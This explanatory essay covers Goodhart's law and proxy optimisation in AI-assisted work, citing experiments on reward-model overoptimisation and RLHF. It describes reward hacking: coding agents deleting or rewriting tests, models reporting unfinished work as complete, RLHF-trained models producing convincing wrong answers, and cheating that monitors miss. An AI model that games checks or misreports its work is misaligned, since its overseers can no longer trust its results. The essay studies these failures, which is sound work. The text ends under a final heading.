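# When AI-assisted work scores better and achieves less: proxy measures that rise while the real goal suffers

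## Proxies, objectives and Goodhart's law

People judge most work by features they can see or count quickly, such as whether a report reads well, a program passes its tests, or a web page draws clicks. These features stand in for results that take longer to appear and are harder to check, such as a sound decision or software that keeps running. The stand-in usually tracks the result well enough to be useful. But when someone works hard to improve the stand-in itself, it can improve without the result improving, and AI tools have greatly reduced the effort this takes.

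Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant for a convincing slide deck on which of the company's brands should get next year's marketing money. The assistant produces an excellent-looking deck in minutes, and the board praises it and backs the recommended brand. But the assistant worked from the sales figures and didn't use the interview notes in the same folder, which explained why the sales trends were about to reverse. The deck was convincing, as the manager had asked, but the company needed it to identify the right brand.

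*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that comes close to this. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group received interview notes and financial data about a company and had to advise its chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. Some worked without AI, some could use GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. The share who picked the right brand was 84.5% without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 and the introduction. Graders who did not know the right answer scored how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, from 1 to 10. The average was about 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4, and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the introduction. The group with the highest scores was therefore also the most often wrong, although the gaps between the two AI groups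 are only marginally significant. Even among consultants who picked the wrong brand, those with AI made a better-sounding case for it.

Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that GPT-4 handled the surface numbers correctly but missed a clue in the interviews, and that the consultants tended to rely on its answer. This result does not establish a general failure rate. The researchers deliberately chose a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, the model dates from 2023, and on 18 tasks that suited it, the consultants with AI worked faster and got better marks. Still, the consultants were experienced and working in their own field, and their advice read better but was wrong more often.

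### Why people use proxies

In the consultants' task, the objective, or the outcome people want, is to pick the right brand. The graders' score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the objective. Optimisation pressure is how hard anyone searches, trains or selects for a high proxy score. A manager who generates twenty decks and keeps the most persuasive applies much more pressure than one who reads a single deck and sends it on.

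There are good reasons to use proxies. A grader can mark a recommendation for coherence in a few minutes. Finding out whether a real company backed the right brand would take a year or longer, and even then no one would know how the other brands would have done with the same money. In the forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth lists everyday proxies, such as test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. Neth grants that proxies let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure.

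Being easy to count makes a measure attractive, especially to large organisations. Lopopolo's article for the business outlet Quartz, *A 50-year-old economics law* (2026), gives the example of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI providers meter use. A company can count the tokens its staff use and report the total to the board, but it has no such figure for the business value of an AI-assisted decision.

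Some proxies do no harm even when they are optimized as far as possible. In one of Neth's examples, two goods, x and y, share a limited budget (x + y ≤ 5), and y counts twice as much as x towards the true value. Maximizing y alone puts the whole budget into y, which also maximizes the true value.

### Reversal and shortfall

In a reversal, the proxy rises while the objective falls. A shortfall is milder, because the objective stays flat or still rises, but much less than the proxy.

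Another of Neth's examples, with slightly different starting points, produces both. Let x be happiness and y be beauty, and let the true value be x + y. Neither can go below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ from exceeding 20, so each further unit of either uses more resources than the last. Beauty is hard to measure, so someone increases only x. The resources run out at x ≈ 4.25, with y at zero.

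- Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, the true value drops from 6 to about 4.25. The proxy rose by 1.25 and the objective fell by 1.75, which is a reversal.
- Starting from x = 2 and y = 2, the true value goes from 4 to about 4.25. The proxy more than doubled and the objective barely moved, which is a shortfall.

An observer who watches only x sees it climb to 4.25 in both cases. The climb is larger in the shortfall, so the observer can't tell from the size of the proxy's improvement which case has occurred, and has to check y or the total.

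Whether the result is a reversal or a shortfall matters for what to do next. After a reversal, people would have done better to leave things alone, whereas after a shortfall they may well have gained something and are mistaken only in believing they gained as much as the proxy suggests.

Applying either label also requires a baseline. The consultants' result counts as a reversal because a comparison group did the same task without AI and chose the right brand more often. If every consultant had used GPT-4, the researchers would have known that about a third of them chose the wrong brand, but not that more would have chosen correctly without it.

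### Where the idea comes from

Several people arrived at the idea at about the same time. The management scholar Steven Kerr published his version in 1975 and updated it twenty years later. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained loudly when the company paid them too little but mostly kept quiet when it paid them too much. New employees soon picked up the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Complaints are a reasonable proxy for errors until staff learn that overpayments rarely produce them.

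In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with incomes, and hence with prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart, who was advising the Bank of England at the time, said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. As he recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. He meant his remark as a throwaway joke, based on limited observations, and did not expect anyone to use it seriously. He later added that the authorities who set a target also want it met, and may look away when others manipulate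 the figures.

The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably made this point before Goodhart.

Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the audit of British universities. McIntyre (2000) points out that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had applied the law to accountability in general a year earlier.

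In their formulations of the law, Goodhart and Strathern both describe a measure that stops being informative, and neither claims that the objective gets worse. A money-supply figure can lose its link to inflation whether inflation rises, falls or stays the same. A shortfall is therefore as good an example of Goodhart's law as a reversal, and anyone who cites the law to show that a metric did harm still needs evidence about the objective.

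Jongwoon Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied surrogation in managers, the habit of treating a measure as the goal itself rather than as an imperfect stand-in for it. Goodhart's central bankers, by contrast, still remembered that they wanted low inflation. According to Lopopolo, surrogation is more likely when the goal is abstract, the measure is concrete, and employees accept the measure in place of the goal, perhaps without noticing. The first two conditions clearly hold when a company uses a token count to measure its progress towards "becoming an AI-driven company".

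Lopopolo sees surrogation in Meta's internal leaderboards, which ranked employees by token use. An engineer could climb such a ranking by running AI agents pointlessly or generating documents that nobody reads. Surrogation may be the right diagnosis, but deliberate gaming would look much the same to an observer. Unlike people who game a measure, people affected by surrogation don't realize that the measure has diverged from the goal, so they have no reason to check.

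### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Goodhart's law applies to any optimiser, but AI researchers have narrower terms for cases in which an AI system does the optimising. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of a task without achieving what its author intended. Its introductory examples are King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. Similarly, a programmer who wants the code fixed might ask a coding assistant to get rid of the failing tests, and the assistant might delete the tests.

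Reward hacking is a form of specification gaming in which a model scores high on its training reward in ways its designers did not want. The training reward is the numerical score that determines which of the model's behaviours training will strengthen. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected score on the true reward. This standard is strict, because a proxy fails if there is even one way to raise its expected score while lowering the true one. But it rules out only reversals, so a proxy whose score could rise indefinitely while the true score stayed the same would pass.

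The slide deck from the beginning is a borderline case. The assistant met the literal request and missed its purpose, which fits the definition of specification gaming. However, it may simply have overlooked the interview notes and then written up its mistake fluently. Nobody could tell which from the deck alone. The result is the same for the company, but the remedies differ. A more capable model might catch the clue, though if training has taught the model to look convincing, making it more capable may only make it more convincing.

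### Who does the optimising

AI-assisted work has three optimisers: the model in training, the person who keeps the best-looking output, and the organisation that sets the targets.

During training, people or automated graders score a model's answers, and the model learns to produce more of whatever scored well. If the graders can't tell good work from work that merely looks good, they reward the appearance of quality. Kerr's list of management follies includes a human counterpart, in which bosses hope for candour but reward good news, "whether it's true or not". Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes a tendency he calls apparent-success-seeking, in which the model makes its work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. In his experience, models were getting better at seeming useful faster than at being useful,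 especially on tasks that are hard to check. He attributes this mainly to poor grading of such tasks in training, and does not think the models were deliberately sabotaging anything. His evidence is mostly personal experience with two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on unusually difficult work, and he gave a roughly 70% chance that the specific problems would shrink greatly within a year.

A person using AI optimises by choosing among its outputs. Manheim and Garrabrant begin with a decision-maker who cannot observe the goal directly and accepts every option whose measured score clears some threshold. In two of the four variants of Goodhart's law that they distinguish, this selection alone can make the measure diverge from the goal, without anyone manipulating anything. Someone who asks for twenty drafts and keeps the most persuasive is doing much the same. If persuasiveness and soundness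 vary independently across the drafts, this choice does not improve soundness, and the result is a shortfall. If the most persuasive drafts persuade because they omit awkward caveats, the result can be a reversal. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the size of these effects depends on how much optimising power goes into the proxy. AI adds to that power, because an analyst who had to write every draft by hand rarely had twenty to choose from. Colleagues who rely on the chosen draft may then receive workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but does not advance the task.

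Organisations apply pressure through what they count and reward. Lopopolo draws on a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which rewarding the easily measured parts of a job draws effort away from the rest. An employee with a target for AI token use has less reason to spend time checking whether the assistant's analysis is right.

These pressures can combine without anyone intending to cheat. A company wants quicker decisions, so it counts finished decks. The manager is short of time and picks the most convincing version. The model's training rewarded convincing answers. Replacing the manager would change little, because the next one would have the same model, the same target and as little time to read the interview notes.

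## How a useful measure turns against the goal

How much harm a proxy does depends on why it differs from the objective. Random error in the measure does relatively little harm. Serious harm occurs when raising the score takes effort away from something else that matters, or when a search for high-scoring outputs finds ones that score well for the wrong reasons. Either can leave people worse off than if they had not optimised at all.

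### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four types by what breaks the link between the measure and the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a team gives five AI assistants a short trial and adopts the one with the highest score. The score reflects both ability and luck with the trial tasks, so the winner was probably lucky as well as good and will probably do worse in daily use than in the trial.

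Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range in which anyone had observed its relation to the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train or select other models. If longer answers were always better in the data a reward model learned from, it will give longer answers higher scores even at lengths where more text no longer helps. In other experiments by Gao and colleagues, the optimised models wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

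In causal Goodhart, people change the measure directly, bypassing whatever used to connect it to the goal. Before AI tools, the writer of a well-organised report had usually spent days with the material, which also improved the analysis. A manager who has an AI assistant reorganise a weak report skips that work, so the report becomes better organised but its analysis stays the same. This is a shortfall because the analysis is no worse than before, but readers can no longer infer much about its quality from the report's polish.

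In adversarial Goodhart, someone who knows the measure exploits it for different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly apocryphal example of British officials in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. An employee who uses up tokens to climb a company leaderboard does much the same. AI systems can also game a measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their findings might not hold for stronger ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists coding agents that rewrite the tests, and models that conceal errors or exploit the blind spots of an AI judge.

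The variants often occur together, and the same symptom can come from more than one. Gao and colleagues also use answer length to illustrate causal Goodhart. In their example, informative answers merely happen to be longer, so selecting for length produces longer answers that are no more informative.

### Noise alone produces a shortfall

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let G be the true quality of an option and M its measured quality, with M = G + noise. Suppose that quality and noise are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The expected true quality of an option that scores m is then

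E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise))

An assistant's expected advantage in use is its advantage in the trial multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and noise vary equally, that share is one half, and an assistant that scored 2 points above average in the trial should be about 1 point better than average in use. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the share is one quarter, and the expected advantage is half a point.

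As long as quality varies, the fraction is above 0 and at most 1, so a higher score always predicts higher quality, though by less than the score suggests. Any single choice may still go wrong, because a poor assistant can have a lucky trial, but on average choosing the higher score never lowers quality. Gao and colleagues point out that if this kind of noise were the only effect, the true score would have to rise whenever the proxy did. In their experiments the true score eventually fell, so there must have been another cause.

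The effect of stricter selection also depends on how the noise is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that with normal noise, the expected value of the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter. With power-law noise, where huge errors are much more common, it can rise at first and then fall, because the very highest scores are mostly huge errors. They estimate that with this kind of noise, picking fewer than roughly the top 14% of options can be counterproductive even when the proxy has a 0.99 correlation with the goal.

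That is a reversal compared with milder selection, but not compared with choosing at random. When noise is independent of quality, a better option is at least as likely to pass the cutoff as a worse one, so at worst, very strict selection loses the gains that milder selection would have made. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the same limit for language models in training. If a reward model makes extreme errors often enough, a language model can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model it started from. Kwa and colleagues also measured the errors of some reward models, and the results were consistent with extreme errors being rarer than that.

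To do worse than random choice, the error has to be connected to the goal. There are two common ways for this to happen.

### Competition for limited effort

Suppose an analyst has one unit of effort to divide between presenting a report (a) and checking it (b), so that a + b = 1. Readers can judge only the presentation, so the proxy is a. The report's real value is √(a·b), so it is worthless if nobody checked it or nobody can follow it.

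| Effort on presentation (the proxy) | Effort on checking | Value of the report (the objective) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the proxy by 80% and cuts the objective from 0.5 to 0.3. The analyst has only moved time from checking to work that readers will notice. This example has no noise, and nobody is cheating.

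The result depends heavily on the starting point. An analyst who has neglected presentation and moves from 0.1 to 0.5 improves both the proxy and the objective, which is why a new target often works well at first. Moving from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the proxy by nine but leaves the objective unchanged.

AI can also increase the total effort, so a report can improve and still be worth less than it could have been. Suppose an assistant doubles the analyst's effective effort to 2, and 90% of it goes into presentation. The report's value is then √(1.8 × 0.2) = 0.6, up from the 0.5 the analyst achieved alone with an even split. An even split of the larger total would have given 1.0, but because the report improved, nobody has much reason to look for the missing 0.4.

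In Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model of pay, a bonus for easily measured tasks draws effort away from other tasks. An employer may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even with a good measure of one task, provided that the employee will do some work without a bonus. Teachers are the standard example, since bonuses for test scores may draw them away from teaching what the tests don't cover.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when it is harmful to leave something out of an AI system's goal. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the system's goal mentions only some. They prove that under two conditions, pursuing any such incomplete goal far enough pushes the person's utility below whatever level one cares to name:

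- **Trade-offs must eventually stop paying.** Going far enough in any direction has to lead somewhere impossible or undesirable. This is typically so when each further unit of an attribute brings less benefit or costs more.
- **Something omitted must be able to fall a long way.** At least one attribute outside the stated goal needs enough room to drop for its loss to outweigh everything else.

Neth's budget example, where maximising y alone did no harm, doesn't meet the condition on trade-offs. In that example, y was worth twice as much as x no matter how much y there already was, so swapping x for y was always worthwhile. The analyst's report doesn't meet the condition on omitted attributes, because the amount of checking can't fall below zero. The worst outcome is a worthless report, whereas the damage in the theorem has no limit.

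Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. If the system starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and about 6.8 each of diversity and wellbeing, total utility is 17.6. It can rise to 20, when all four are at 5. Once the system has maximised this proxy, revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each, diversity and wellbeing are at zero, and total utility is 14.1. If the system could hold the omitted attributes steady, every gain in the proxy would be a real gain, which is the reasoning behind guardrail metrics.

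Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. The model could write at most 256 tokens and had to put its verdict at the end, so the rewarded features competed with the verdict for space. The average answer grew from 107 to 193 words, most answers hit the limit, and many stopped before reaching a verdict. On 320 test questions, the share with a usable verdict fell from 90% to 11%, and accuracy fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%.

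When the trained model did give a verdict, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56% before training, but that is based on about 35 answers. Sahoo and Shenk have not rerun the test with a higher limit, so they can't rule out that the model also learned to avoid giving a verdict. They made the reward crude on purpose, so the size of the collapse doesn't predict how large the effect would be in commercial products. But the mechanism, in which text that earned reward took up the space needed for the answer, does carry over.

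### Rare outputs that exploit the measure

A reversal can also happen when nothing competes for effort, if the measure overrates an unusual kind of output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a model answers a question in one of three ways. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that graders like, such as a confident tone.

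| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before any optimisation, the average proxy score is about 0.55 and the average quality about 0.74. The proxy looks excellent at this stage because it correctly ranks A above B, the model rarely answers C, and the correlation between proxy and quality across the model's answers is about 0.88. But C has the highest proxy score, so training that maximises the score will end with a model that always answers C. The average proxy score is then 0.64 and the average quality 0.40.

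Someone who generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one gets the same result more gradually. With Gans's numbers, the averages come out as follows:

| Answers generated | Average proxy score of the one kept | Average quality of the one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| No limit | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Choosing among four answers clearly improves quality, because it mostly weeds out B. With twenty, C appears often enough that the person would have done slightly better to take the first answer. Between twenty and a hundred, quality falls by more than a third while the proxy rises by 0.01, so anyone watching the proxy would still see slow improvement.

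Testing the proxy on a sample of ordinary answers would not give much warning either, because a sample of thirty has a better than even chance of containing no C.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised GPT-3-type models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

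They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the table above. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To express how much optimisation had taken place, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold score R well:

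- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the original model. Roughly, α reflects how strongly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit declines. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once the score falls below zero, the formulas predict a model worse than the original.

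Gao and colleagues guessed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, so it predicted results beyond the data it was based on. Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Making the optimised model larger barely changed where the gold score peaked. The researchers attribute the eventual fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy model learned from.

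The main weakness is that the "true" score also came from a model. The experiment shows how a small AI grader's scores come to differ from a larger one's when answers are optimised against the small grader. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't measure any gap between the labels and what people actually want. OpenAI reported a similar pattern in tasks such as summarisation when describing its work on models like GPT-3. Reinforcement learning could typically reach a divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to reach the same divergence.

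Later studies have found the same curve in other settings, but they have also found that it isn't inevitable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

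*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy can overrate every answer by the same amount and still rank them perfectly, so picking the top one does no harm. It cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that the true score may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory and experiments, the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human or simulated comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks doing harm. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons,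 for example from a thousand to a million. Aouad and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters as their source of truth.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if a higher score on it can never mean a worse result on the real goal. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. If each room is either cleaned or not, this proxy is unhackable, because any higher score means at least one more clean room, which at worst makes up for a neglected kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

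Even the better proxy, which rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, can fail when a robot's behavior is random. For example, one robot might clean only the attic, every day, while another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. The proxy gives them scores of 1 and 0.9, but the owner would score them 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose among its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every possible behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every behaviour the same score. This holds even if we consider only behaviours that score close to the maximum. If the system can choose only from a finite list of behaviours, some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor a perfect copy of the true ranking, but the proxy in use may not be one. A language model,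 which picks its words by probability, is closer to the first case than a person choosing among three finished drafts is.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because under it a proxy may count as hackable solely due to behaviour that training would never find. They note that developers had so far usually avoided reward hacking by taking some care. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who optimised hand-made imperfect proxies in nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

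*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states formally. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference behaviour, such as that of the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it yields a lower true reward than the reference behaviour did. Gans's example meets this definition because the correlation starts at 0.88 and quality ends at 0.40, below the original 0.74.

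### The surrogate paradox

Medicine has long relied on correlated proxies, called surrogate endpoints. A trial that waits for deaths takes years, whereas blood pressure or heart rhythm responds within weeks. Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment makes patients worse off even though it improves the surrogate and better surrogate values are associated with better health.

A well-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the late 1980s. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths. The trial's investigators first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned only the patients who had improved on this proxy to continue the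 drug or take a placebo.

Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs were supposed to prevent arrhythmia, and they did reduce the minor disturbances that doctors could count on a monitor. But they increased fatal arrhythmias, which caused most of the additional deaths.

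Extra beats may partly be a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them leaves the damage as it was. That alone would only have made the drugs useless. They were deadly because they can also set off dangerous heart rhythms, an effect that the count of extra beats did not measure.

GPT-4 may have affected the consultants in the brand experiment in a similar way. It made their recommendations clearer and, separately, gave many of the consultants the wrong answer. If the firm had checked beforehand, using work done without AI, it could have found that clear recommendations tended to be correct and still had no warning of the problem, because the wrong answers came from GPT-4.

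## How training teaches models to look successful

Training can produce a model that argues well for the wrong brand, even though no developer intends it. This happens because training strengthens whatever behavior scored well, and scores often depend on how the work looks.

A language model first learns to predict text. It then usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks from a developer and a reward function scores each attempt (Hu, Ward and colleagues, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, 2026). The score may come from a person, a reward model, or an automatic check such as a set of software tests. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats.

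Sahoo and Shenk trained their legal model with a common version of this method, Group Relative Policy Optimisation. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and attempts with a negative one less likely.

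Suppose a model makes four attempts at cleaning up a dataset. The first finishes the job. The second and third leave a difficult part undone and say so. The fourth leaves the same part undone but reports that everything is finished. The grader gives 1 for a finished job and 0.4 for an honest partial one, and it accepts the fourth report as true. The scores are 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training therefore encourages the false report as strongly as the finished job and discourages the two honest reports.

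A more careful grader would help, but perhaps less than one might expect. If the grader catches false reports with probability p and gives them zero, a false report scores 1 − p on average. An honest report of partial work that scores 0.4 does better only if p is above 0.6, so a grader who catches half of false reports still teaches the model to make them. If the honest report scores only 0.1, the grader has to catch more than 90% of false ones.

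A model can learn to look successful without intending to deceive. It's enough that some of its attempts overstate what they achieved, perhaps by accident at first, and that the grader doesn't notice.

### What graders miss

Much of the human feedback companies use comes from anonymous, untrained users who may spend about a minute on a comparison. In that time they can judge tone, structure and apparent thoroughness, but they can't rerun an analysis.

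More time doesn't help with parts of the work that the grader can't check. Tests can show that a program returns the right output for certain inputs, but not that another programmer could maintain it. If the model gets the same score whether or not it does the unchecked part properly, training gives it no reason to do that part, and a limit on length or time encourages the model to skip it.

The grader may also rely on the model's own account of its work. After a long task, the final summary may be the only part short enough to read in full, so it is an easy place to gain points.

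One remedy is to add a monitor that lowers the score when it detects cheating. But Hu and colleagues point out that monitors make mistakes, and training against one can reinforce whatever cheating it misses. A monitor that works well early in training may therefore fail to detect cheating by the end.

### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on real people. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reward comes from people's judgments, usually through a reward model.

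In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models. The second task was programming, where there weren't enough human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

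Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
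|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval went up in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. More of the evaluators' judgments were wrong than before, so anyone who relied on them was worse off. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

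The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the model's wrong programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators relied on simple tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier model's passed 58%, yet only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the questions, the model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and its made-up evidence more convincing.

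Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the original result came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

These models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers made the programming reward as easy to satisfy as a hurried evaluator. The error rates are therefore mostly of historical interest, but the mechanism is still relevant. A related problem reached a released product in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made ChatGPT too flattering.

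### Rewarding a lawyerly style

The legal experiment from the previous section is a cruder case, with no human graders. Sahoo and Shenk rewarded their model for citations, jargon and length, and most of its answers ended before they reached a verdict. They also logged a "true" reward, not used in training, of +1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Over about 15,000 scored attempts, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero.

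Those two curves show a shortfall, but the fall in accuracy from 50% to 7% is a reversal. The true reward stayed flat while accuracy fell because the signed reward scores a missing verdict no lower than a random guess, on average. On the 320 test questions, the original model gave 160 right verdicts and 128 wrong ones, for an average reward of 0.10. The trained model gave about 23 right and 12 wrong, for an average of 0.03. This leaves a client who needs an answer to every question much worse off, but a client who would have acted on the original model's verdicts, which were little better than guesses, has lost very little.

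Leaving out the verdict was also the sensible response to this reward. Sahoo and Shenk prove that if a proxy scores only surface features and doesn't penalise a missing answer, a policy that never commits to an answer scores at least as well as any other policy with the same surface features. A bare "Answer: Yes" earned about −1.1, while the average reward in the second half of training was about 1.0. A bonus for correctness would have had to exceed roughly 2 to make a short correct answer competitive.

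The trained model's answers looked more like legal work. The researchers extracted twelve case names from one set of answers, and all twelve passed an automatic format check, which can't establish whether a case exists. Five of the twelve were "Boxx v. Long", which the researchers think is a memorised pattern.

This was one model and one training run, but a grader who skims a legal memo may respond to much the same features.

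### Apparent-success-seeking in daily use

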